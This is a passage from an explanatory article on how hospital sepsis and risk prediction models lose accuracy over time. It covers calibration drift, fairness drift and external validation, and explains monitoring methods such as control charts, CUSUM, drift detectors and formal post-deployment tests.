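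*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* supports the first two explanations with data from Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. When each prediction was judged separately over the following eight hours, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all intensive care patients have abnormal vital signs, so the model has less information to tell them apart and gives them similar scores.

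Counting whole stays, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, and ranking them below admitted patients raises the AUROC. The same effect probably inflates the results from Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours. For a hospital that wants alerts mainly for its wards, the AUROC for admitted patients is more relevant, and it may be far below the overall figure.

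Michigan's PPV was half of Oregon's, 13% against 26%, partly because sepsis was less common among the Michigan patients in the analysis. If Michigan's specificity had been 88%, as in Oregon, instead of 83%, its PPV would have been about 18%. Weaker discrimination therefore accounts for about 5 of the 13 percentage points, and the lower prevalence of sepsis accounts for the other 8.

It is harder to say how much fine-tuning helps. All four health systems tuned the model before launch, so Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy to compare. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 of its own encounters and matched the results Epic had reported from its development sites. The study gives local training as a possible explanation. But the per-stay AUROC and PPV that Tuttle and colleagues found for the untuned model around Boston fall within the range of the tuned sites. The patients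 were different, and a tuned model might have done better on Tuttle's patients, but the comparison suggests that patient mix matters at least as much as tuning. A hospital could measure the effect of tuning by running a tuned and an untuned copy silently on the same patients.

Many hospitals still use version 1. According to Epic's figures, 125 health care organisations ran version 1 and 78 ran version 2 in May 2025. By August, 95 ran version 2. Organisations still on version 1 have good reason to test version 2, because it consistently performed better in the four-system study.

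### What counts as sepsis

The Mass General Brigham study also shows how much a model's accuracy depends on the definition of the event. The model scored 198,494 encounters in a silent trial between March and August 2024, and the study compared the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research. Medicare uses SEP-1 for quality reporting. The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event for surveillance, and it requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction.

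| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPV and warning time are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. The model ranked patients most accurately under the SEP-1 definition, even though it was not trained on that definition. This is probably because SEP-1 dates onset from when a patient has abnormal vital signs or blood counts together with organ dysfunction, which the model uses directly as inputs. The PPV was lower for SEP-1 than for Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition.

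A vendor's AUROC and a hospital's own are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition of sepsis. Differing definitions account for some of the confusion about version 1. Its AUROC was 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan test, which used a definition based on SEP-1, and 0.83 in a study elsewhere that identified sepsis from billing codes. A hospital's measured accuracy could also rise or fall suddenly, with the same model and patients, if it adopts the revised Adult Sepsis Event that officials are considering.

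### Why calibration usually decays before discrimination

As a model ages, its predicted risks usually stop matching observed rates well before it loses the ability to rank patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate of 2.8%. Over the decade, its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

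Models of kidney injury at the Veterans Affairs hospitals showed the same pattern. Researchers fitted them to patients from 2003 and tested them on patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Calibration drifted with every method the researchers tried, from logistic regression to neural networks.

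The arithmetic behind this pattern is simple. Suppose an event becomes rarer, but patients who have it look the same as before, and so do patients who don't. The correct new risk for each patient then follows from the old prediction, with both expressed as odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't):

$$\text{new odds}=\text{predicted odds}\times\frac{\text{odds of the event now}}{\text{odds of the event in the training data}}$$

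If sepsis falls from 6% of patients to 3%, the fraction on the right is about 0.48, and every prediction is now too high. A predicted risk of 50% should be 33%, 20% should be 11%, and 5% should be 2.5%. But the formula multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the ranking of patients stays the same and the AUROC does not change.

The AUROC falls only when a model ranks patients by risk less accurately. This happens if particular predictors gain or lose importance, or if patients become more alike and so harder to tell apart. Much of what changes at one hospital from year to year, such as better anaesthesia or nursing, lowers the risk of most patients together, so it damages calibration first. Differences between hospitals are often larger and make the ranking worse too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76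 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for the greater similarity of the new patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from patient mix.

Hospitals that use scores only to rank patients can tolerate poor calibration for a while. But most alerts depend on a fixed threshold, so if scores drift upwards, staff get more alerts for the same number of cases. This problem could have arisen in the surgical data that Davis and colleagues studied. Recorded illness increased, with renal failure in 11.5% of patients in 2013 and 14.6% over the following decade, yet unplanned readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The readmission model identified a growing share of readmissions while its overall accuracy declined, as you would expect if it were flagging more and more patients.

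### The COVID-19 years

The pandemic was the most severe recent test of live models because it changed patients, treatments and staffing within weeks. Davis and colleagues cite reports that a sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% in the early months, after which the hospital temporarily switched it off. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite the same reports for an alert rate that more than doubled. Both figures can be right if the first is the rise in total alerts and the second is the rise in alerts per patient, since many hospitals had fewer patients than usual that spring. At Michigan, the model for *Clostridioides difficile* infection ranked patients by risk about as well as before in the pandemic year, but its calibration worsened.

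Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no such disruption in their own models, which predicted delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. These were a community hospital in Nürtingen and the heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, with more than 180,000 cases at each. The researchers trained the models on earlier years and tested them on data up to 2021, and no AUROC changed significantly from one year to another. The sepsis model in Nürtingen, for example, had an AUROC of 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021.

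In the same study, however, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury at either site. The team suspects that the labels caused the shifts, because hospital coders assign the diagnoses of sepsis and delirium at discharge and their habits change, whereas the label for kidney injury comes from laboratory values.

In Nürtingen, the share of patients with a sepsis alert also rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. Sepsis did not become more common over that period. Its rate fell from 1.7% to 1.2% in 2020 and returned to 1.7% in 2021. Even if the model had flagged every sepsis case, its PPV would have been only about 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, so COVID-19 was not the main cause. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it came from longer records, which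 give the model more data to process. However, records also grew at the heart centre, where the sepsis alert rate stayed at about 13%.

The study concludes that the models remained as useful as before, because their net benefit did not change significantly. That conclusion depends on the small weight that net benefit gives to false alerts. At the Nürtingen sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, one true alert offsets about 36 false ones, so an extra five false alerts per hundred patients barely lowers the net benefit. The nurses who had to answer those alerts might have found the models less useful than before.

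The German results and the reports of disruption may conflict less than they seem to. The disruption came in the first months, and a yearly average can hide a few months of poor accuracy. The German team also tested its models in simulation, on past records scored at discharge, when each record was complete. A live model has to score patients on their first day, with many test results outstanding and a new disease on the ward. Several members of the team worked for Dedalus, the company that developed the models. Their finding is good evidence that a locally trained model can still rank patients by risk during an upheaval, but weaker evidence that staff using it live would have noticed no change.

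### Accuracy that drifts apart between groups

A model's average performance can also stay steady while its performance gets worse for some patients. Davis and colleagues call this *fairness drift*. They used operations from 2013 to fit three models that predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with white patients. One measure was accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly at a fixed threshold.

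At the start, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. Some gap is unavoidable if both groups share a threshold, because complications were rarer among women, but the gap widened in all three models over the decade. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. The readmission model's accuracy also fell for both races, but the gap between them stayed the same.

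Gaps in calibration between Black and white patients, by contrast, were mostly stable. In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed the same. So a hospital needs to look at each group's results as well as the difference between them, and to decide beforehand which measure matters for the decision at hand.

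Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends and used a stricter significance threshold instead of correcting for the number of tests. Only 9% of the operations were on women, and the quarterly numbers were too small to analyse races other than Black and white. Even so, the results suggest that an audit at launch cannot establish whether a model will remain equally accurate across groups. Wong and colleagues audited version 2 of the Epic model and found no group for which it did notably better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. But their audit covered a single period just after launch at each site, and the gaps among the veterans took years to develop. Updating the models for the whole population did not reliably close those gaps. It improved the pneumonia model for both races, but the gap between them remained.

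### Can any model be validated for good?

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from such cases that nobody should call a model "validated". They argue that a good result at one hospital describes only that hospital at that time, and that even good results at dozens of hospitals can't guarantee a good result at the next. Their example is a model that predicts death from COVID-19 in hospital, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range at a new hospital was 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration was expected to vary even more, with actual deaths anywhere from a quarter of the number predicted to nearly double it.

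Some models stay accurate at a new hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed to predict delirium, partly from clinicians' notes. Its developers ran it live, without retraining, at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, where patients were older and differed in their diagnoses, ethnic background and rate of dementia. The AUROC there was 0.91, compared with 0.94 at the first hospital, and the PPV was higher, at 25.9% compared with 19.4%.

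This is a real success, but the test was fairly easy because both hospitals belong to one health system and the model covered only patients aged 60 and over outside intensive care. Other delirium models have done worse on outside data; *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care*, a review, describes one whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78. At Morningside, the share of patients in whom staff detected delirium also rose from 9% to 20% a month after launch. If the newly detected cases resembled the old ones, a prediction of 20% that had been right before launch would now correspond to a risk of about 37%. The model could therefore need recalibration within months of launch, even if it still ranked patients as well as before.

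*Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review of 29 studies, found that more complex algorithms did not consistently perform better or transfer better to new settings. It also found that researchers reported calibration less consistently than AUROC, so published evidence that a model transfers well often covers only AUROC, which holds up better than calibration.

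Van Calster and colleagues are strictly right, since no past test can rule out a future change. But the evidence does not suggest that every model is equally fragile. If a model has a strong AUROC at several similar hospitals, it is reasonable to expect it to rank patients usefully at the next one. Thresholds and predicted percentages transfer much less well, as the spread from 14 to 37 in the Epic study shows, so a hospital should work them out from its own patients.

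Small hospitals will find validation difficult because they have few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the event. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together recorded 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months under the Sepsis-3 definition, just above the lower limit. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition they had only 31, and the confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.82 to 0.94, which is wider than the gap between the AUROCs at Michigan and MetroHealth.

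## How can a hospital tell that a model is getting worse?

A model can lose accuracy while the software keeps running and the scores still look plausible. Nurses who already expect most alerts to be false may not notice a few more. A hospital therefore has to track several signals, some available within minutes and others only after months. Comparing predictions with outcomes is the only direct test of accuracy, but it takes the longest, and the faster signals give indirect evidence at best.

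### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | Available after | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Minutes | Failed runs, missing or late data, changed units | Wrong data that look normal |
| Inputs | Hours to days | A new patient mix, new tests or recording habits | Whether predictions have become wrong |
| Scores and alert rate | Hours to days | Input changes large enough to affect staff | Whether the model is worse or the patients are sicker |
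| Staff responses | Days | Lost trust, changes in workflow | Whether staff judged the alerts correctly |
| Accuracy against outcome labels | Days to months | Fewer correct alerts, risks that are too high or low | The cause, or anything since the latest labels |

Faults in the data feed can make predictions wrong immediately. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish gradual shifts from anomalies, such as a missing value or a default placeholder, and warn that a single anomaly can produce a confident wrong prediction. For example, a laboratory might switch its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre. A normal result of 1.0 would become 88, and the model would treat a healthy patient as having kidney failure. A simple range check would catch this on the next run. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled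 tools* points out that correcting this kind of technical error can sometimes restore a model's performance. Analysts should therefore check the feeds before they suspect the model when any slower signal changes.

Monitoring the inputs can detect subtler changes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an example at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organisation. Clalit used a model to estimate chronically ill patients' risk of hospital admission, so that nurses could decide whom to follow up first. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Analysts then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the shift. By 18 months, the uncorrected shift would have moved the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%.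 The system had detected a real change in the data, but that change would have affected few decisions. The same shift in an input with more weight could have had a much larger effect.

The distribution of scores reflects all the inputs, weighted by their influence on the model, so it is often more useful to monitor than any single input. The alert rate is an even simpler measure. At the German hospital in Nürtingen, counting sepsis alerts would have shown their yearly rise, but could not have ruled out a real rise in sepsis as the cause.

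Staff responses to alerts can provide a same-day estimate of PPV. At San Diego, a growing share of replies that there is no suspected infection may mean that more alerts are false, or that nurses have begun to dismiss alerts out of habit. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical models after launch, found that workflow signals tracked declining performance more consistently than changes in the patient population did.

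Outcome labels resolve most of these doubts, but they take time. A sepsis label can take several days, as at San Diego, and a label for readmission within 30 days takes at least 30 days. A hospital can calculate PPV using labels only for patients who triggered alerts, but it needs labels for everyone else as well to calculate sensitivity. Treatment prompted by an alert can also prevent the event, which makes a correct alert look false.

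The hospital plans some changes itself, so it doesn't need to detect them. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest that the people monitoring a model subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, so they hear about a new treatment guideline before it affects the data.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The simplest check on calibration is the *observed-to-expected ratio*. Analysts count the events and divide by the sum of the predicted risks:

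$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\text{number of events}}{\text{sum of predicted risks}}$$

If the predicted risks for 1,000 patients add up to 40 but only 30 patients have the event, the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.75, and the model is overestimating risk. For EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model whose predictions drifted upwards, this ratio fell from 0.73 in 2001 to 0.37 in 2011.

The ratio is unreliable when events are few. With about 100 events, chance can move it by roughly 20% in either direction, and with 10 events by about 60%. It can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 500 patients, of whom 5% have the event, and a 2% risk for another 500, of whom 7% do. The model predicts 60 events in total and 60 occur, so the ratio is 1.0 even though the predicted risks are wrong for both groups.

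Analysts can check a model's calibration by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of its predictions. In a well-calibrated model, the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. *Validation is not enough* recommends recalculating the slope or intercept on a rolling basis, because calibration failed early and the AUROC or an alert count may not show the change.

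### How long a control chart takes

Any of these figures will vary from week to week by chance. In quality control, this is called *common-cause* variation, while variation caused by an unexpected change in the system is called *special-cause* variation. A *control chart* separates the two by plotting a figure over time between limits that show its normal range. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites work that used related methods, called sequential tests, to study clinicians rather than software. The tests were applied retrospectively to deaths in two British scandals, one involving children's heart surgery in Bristol and the other the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor and serial killer.

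The usual limits lie three standard deviations (three sigma) from the expected value. If a hospital has 200 alerts a week and a PPV of 20%, the standard deviation of the weekly PPV is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{200}}=0.028$$

The lower limit is therefore 20% minus 8.5 percentage points, or 11.5%.

Suppose the PPV falls to 15% and stays there. Most weekly results will be close to 15%, well above the limit, and only about one in twelve will fall below it by chance. The chart will therefore take about 12 weeks on average to signal the drop. By then, staff will have answered about 2,400 alerts, and 120 more of them will have been false than if the PPV had not fallen.

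Pooling the alerts by month gives 800 alerts per point and halves the standard deviation. The lower limit rises to 15.8%, and a month with a true PPV of 15% has a 73% chance of falling below it. The average wait for a signal drops to about six weeks. But a monthly chart is slower to detect a severe failure. If the PPV fell to 5%, the weekly chart would almost certainly signal in the first week, while the monthly chart would show nothing until the end of the month.

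*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, describes the same trade-off in choosing how many recent patients to use for updating. A short window reflects changes quickly but may contain too few patients, while a long one is slower to reflect them. The models' developers chose the latest 2,000 patients.

PPV also falls when the event becomes rarer, so a lower PPV does not prove that the model has changed. At a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, a drop in sepsis from 4% to 2.9% of patients lowers the PPV from 20% to 15%. Plotting the sepsis rate alongside the PPV would make this visible. To account for seasonal changes, Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected value for each period and charting how far the observed value differs from it.

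### CUSUM charts

An ordinary control chart judges each point separately, so it wastes the evidence in a run of slightly poor weeks. A *cumulative sum (CUSUM)* chart adds that evidence up. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the standard formula for detecting a rise. For a fall in PPV, with the sign reversed, it is

$$U_t=\max(0,\;U_{t-1}+\mu_0-X_t-K),\qquad K=\frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{2}$$

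Here $X_t$ is this week's PPV, $\mu_0$ is the normal PPV and $\mu_1$ is the lower value the hospital wants to detect quickly. The sum $U_t$ starts at zero, and the chart signals when $U_t$ exceeds a limit, $H$. Subtracting $K$ keeps small random dips from accumulating, and the zero floor stops a long period of high PPV from masking a later decline.

In the example, $\mu_0$ is 20% and $\mu_1$ is 15%, so $K$ is 2.5 percentage points. Each week adds 17.5 minus the week's PPV. With $H$ set at 8, four poor weeks could look like this:

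| Week | PPV | Added | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 13% | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 14% | 3.5 | 10.0 |

The chart signals in week 4, although no single week came near the 11.5% limit of the ordinary chart.

Analysts choose $H$ by deciding how often they can tolerate a false alarm. The *average run length* is the average time until the chart signals, and it should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Standard approximations give these values for a fall from 20% to 15%:

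| Chart | Average delay | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, three-sigma | 12 weeks | 14 years |
| Monthly, three-sigma | 6 weeks | 62 years |
| Weekly, two-sigma | 2.5 weeks | 10 months |
| Weekly CUSUM, *H* = 8 points | 4 weeks | 14 years |

The CUSUM chart detects deterioration three times as fast as the weekly three-sigma chart at the same rate of false alarms. A two-sigma chart is faster than either, and its one false alarm every ten months may be acceptable if checking it takes an analyst an afternoon. False alarms will be more frequent in practice than in the table, because the calculation treats alerts as independent. One patient can trigger several alerts, which makes the weekly PPV more variable.

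Franck and colleagues have also developed a CUSUM chart for calibration. It generalises an earlier chart for surgical deaths that took account of how ill each patient was before the operation. After each outcome, the software compares how likely that outcome was under the model's predicted risk, $p$, with how likely it was under an adjusted risk, $g$, that represents a particular kind of miscalibration. The sum grows by the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

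$$y\ln\frac{g}{p}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-g}{1-p}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A hospital might want to know, for example, whether the true odds have halved. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the adjusted risk would be 11%. If the patient stays well, the sum rises by 0.105, and if the patient has the event, it falls by 0.588. A patient with a predicted risk of 2% who stays well adds only 0.010, because that outcome was expected either way.

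The method needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could use it on a vendor's model without knowing how the model works. But Franck and colleagues tested it on simulated data and an image classifier, not on hospital patients.

### The Vanderbilt detector

In 2020, Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center introduced a detector for clinical models as an alternative to updating them on fixed schedules. It combines a continually updated calibration curve with a test for growing error.

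The calibration curve is a small logistic regression that converts the model's predicted risk into the event's recent rate among patients with that prediction. Whenever an outcome arrives, *online stochastic gradient descent* adjusts the curve slightly to fit that outcome better. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% begin to have the event only 12% of the time, the curve's output for them gradually falls from 20% towards 12%.

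The calibration error is the distance between a patient's predicted risk and the current curve. A second procedure, *adaptive windowing* (Adwin), keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, the software raises an alarm and drops the older part. The test is one-sided, so an improvement does not trigger an alarm. The window grows while the model is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to fix its length in advance. Analysts can use the recent patients left in the window to update the model.

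The developers reported that the detector accurately identified calibration drift in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, where they knew when the drift began, the windows contained mostly data from after that point.

Davis and colleagues later ran the detector over ten years of operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals and updated their models when it raised an alarm. They recalibrated the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times. Four of the twelve recalibrations came in 2014, the first year after training, four between 2016 and 2018, and four in 2020. Updating every six months, as the American College of Surgeons does with its quality benchmarking model, would have meant 20 updates for each model.

 

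The detector monitors only calibration. In the models for deaths and pneumonia, the updates kept calibration stable but did not restore the share of patients classified correctly at the fixed threshold. A hospital that uses the detector should therefore also chart PPV and the number of alerts. Only the calibration curve has to be logistic, so the detector can also monitor other types of model. Davis and colleagues used it on random forests, which combine many decision trees, although Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression models.

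### Small groups of patients

An overall chart can stay within its limits while the model gets worse for some patients, so hospitals need charts for subgroups too. Subgroup charts take much longer to detect a decline. If a group accounts for a tenth of the alerts in the earlier example, it has 80 alerts a month. A monthly three-sigma chart would take about five years on average to detect a fall in that group's PPV from 20% to 15%. A weekly CUSUM chart with a false alarm every 14 years would take about six months.

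Narrower control limits shorten the delay in detecting a decline but raise more false alarms, and monitoring more groups separately adds to them. Ten groups with weekly charts that flag only declines beyond two sigma would produce about one false alarm a month.

*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, applied a CUSUM chart to the gap in performance between patients who had Medicaid or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. Its developers introduced artificial drift and tried three alarm limits across 48 runs. They warn that the average detection delay can make a strict limit look better than it is, because the average leaves out drifts that the chart never detects. They recommend no default limit, so each hospital has to weigh the harm of late detection against the work of reviewing false alarms, and set the limit using its own data from a stable period.

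A hospital can reduce the number of charts by choosing before launch the few groups for which a decline in the model's performance would be most harmful or most likely. It may have to accept quarterly or yearly results for these groups.

### When outcomes arrive late

The delays calculated so far don't include the wait for labels. If a sepsis label takes a week to arrive, each delay is a week longer. For a model that predicts death within a year, even a perfect chart would show how the model performed a year ago.

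*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured this effect for a simulated mental health model that scored 300 people a day. The alarm was set to go off when PPV fell more than 5% below its starting value. With instant labels, it went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation.

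Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect a decline without outcome data. The most common is a *two-sample test*, which compares recent inputs with those from a reference period and estimates how likely a difference that large would be if nothing had changed. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* does this for one variable at a time. It compares the share of patients below each value in the two periods and takes the largest difference. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares many variables at once by checking whether patients within each period resemble one another more than they resemble patients from the other period.

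A statistically significant change may be too small to affect care. At the usual 5% significance level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference of about 6 percentage points with 1,000 patients in each period, and 0.9 points with 50,000. Even a large change can be harmless. If a surgical hospital begins to admit more young patients, the model's inputs change, but its predictions may be just as accurate for each patient as before.

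A more serious problem is that a model can become inaccurate while its inputs and scores stay the same. Suppose a model predicts death after surgery from information collected before the operation, and the hospital then halves the number of deaths by improving its anaesthesia. The patients arriving for surgery haven't changed, so the inputs and scores haven't either, but every predicted risk is now about twice the true one. No test of the inputs or scores can detect this, however many patients it includes. The observed-to-expected ratio would show it by falling to about 0.5.

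In the mental health simulation, PPV fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without labels reliably detected the drop.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Another approach estimates accuracy from the predicted risks. If the patients behind 200 alerts have an average predicted risk of 20% and the model is well calibrated, about 40 of the alerts should be correct, so the estimated PPV is 20%. The hospital can calculate this on the day of the alerts. If the patient mix changes so that more alerts come from patients just above the threshold, the average risk falls and the estimate correctly falls with it.

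The estimate is reliable only if the model is well calibrated. If the relation between inputs and sepsis changes so that only 30 of the 200 alerts are correct, the predicted risks still average 20%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates typically overstate performance when that relation changes. Calibration is usually the first property to decay, so the estimate is least reliable when the model is getting worse.

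Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method meant to ignore harmless changes. They train a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of one. Using data from before launch, they draw many of these models, measure the share of patients for whom each disagrees with the main model, and record the largest share. They repeat this on random samples to get a normal range. After launch, the software does the same with new patients and raises an alarm if disagreement is unusually high, which suggests that the training data did not determine what to predict for patients like these.

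The team tested the method on heart disease data from several hospitals, a large set of internal medicine records and other data, and reported few false alarms and detection competitive with other methods. The method's mathematical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions about how the data change, because it uses inputs alone and would miss the improvement in anaesthesia.

### The Toronto study

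*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests on hospital records. The team used the records of 143,049 patients in general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network for data that change over time, predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital in the next two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

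To choose a detector, the researchers added artificial changes to the data and compared several methods. The best one applied maximum mean discrepancy to the outputs of a model trained on the reference data rather than to the 91 inputs. This reduces the number of variables and mostly filters out input changes that do not affect predictions.

The detector found shifts between younger and older patients and for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care institutions, but not between men and women. It also found a shift when models moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, produced shifts. Changes in ordering habits can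 therefore matter more than a new laboratory method.

AUROC fell sharply for some groups of patients when BNP and D-dimer testing shifted. It fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Some of these groups were small, so the estimates may be unstable.

The detector's results depended on the period compared. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with a 14-day rolling window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

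Subasri and colleagues also tested *continual updating*, in which the software retrains the model on recent patients when it detects a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. They report that it raised AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups with reported results. An improvement is plausible, but its reported size is not a safe basis for planning. The team also tried many update settings in simulation, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of the best one.

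### Should formal tests be standard?

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. It cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

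Their framework begins with tests for a change in the data. If there is one, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital can tolerate:

$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau$$

A hospital can test whether a model's performance has fallen from its pre-launch level by more than an acceptable amount. It acts only if the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that the fall is within that limit. It can also test whether performance has dropped below a fixed minimum. A further test compares the patients the model got right and wrong in each period, which can reveal a decline among some patients that the average hides. Analysts then look for the subgroup with the largest fall.

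Dolin and colleagues prefer this to three alternatives. Models that learn continuously need frequent labels and are hard to audit because they keep changing. Bayesian methods that estimate when a change occurred depend on assumptions that hospitals can rarely check. *Conformal prediction*, which attaches a range of possible outcomes to each prediction, often signals a problem only after performance has dropped, and it does not identify the cause.

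However, a hospital that tests performance only after detecting a change in the inputs will miss a fall in performance like the one in the anaesthesia example. Dolin and colleagues include a test for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, but it requires labels. A hospital that has labels should test performance whether or not the inputs have changed.

Getting enough labels is also the main practical obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 20% to 15%, at the 5% significance level, a hospital needs about 700 labelled alerts from each period. If it tolerates a fall of two points and wants to show that the fall is larger, it needs about 2,000. Where software can assign the labels from the record, the hospital has to wait for enough of them to accumulate, but if a clinician has to read each chart for ten minutes, 700 labels take about 117 hours. Dolin and colleagues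 suggest labelling the most informative cases or using a faster substitute, such as 30-day instead of 90-day readmission, but acknowledge that substitutes add errors and can also drift.

A second objection is that repeated testing produces false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper, points out that researchers usually judge detectors by how well they find artificial shifts, while hospitals and companies run them continuously on many inputs. P-WIN, the Philadelphia intensive care model, has 550 inputs. Testing each one weekly at the 5% level would produce about 27 false alarms a week even if nothing changed. Dolin and colleagues point to procedures that limit the share of false alarms across many tests, though stricter limits also make real changes harder to detect. Their tests also assume that observations within each period are independent, but repeated scores from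 one patient are not.

These objections are reasons not to test everything, but a hospital can still choose error rates in advance. For most sepsis models, it can cover the main risks with automatic checks on the data feed, a weekly count of alerts, and CUSUM charts of PPV and calibration. Staff can then examine the input distributions only when one of these checks raises an alarm and they need to find the cause, which spares them from investigating hundreds of changes that have not affected any patient.

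## What happens to measured accuracy when staff act on the alerts?

Measured positive predictive value (PPV) can fall because the alerts are working. Suppose a model warns that a patient will soon need a breathing tube, a nurse calls the doctor, and early treatment makes the tube unnecessary. The outcome label shows no event, so the hospital counts the alert as false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls this kind of treatment a *confounding medical intervention*. The model appears less accurate as its alerts prevent more events. A silent trial avoids this problem because staff don't see the scores and so can't act on them, but it ends at launch.

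### A useful model that appears to fail

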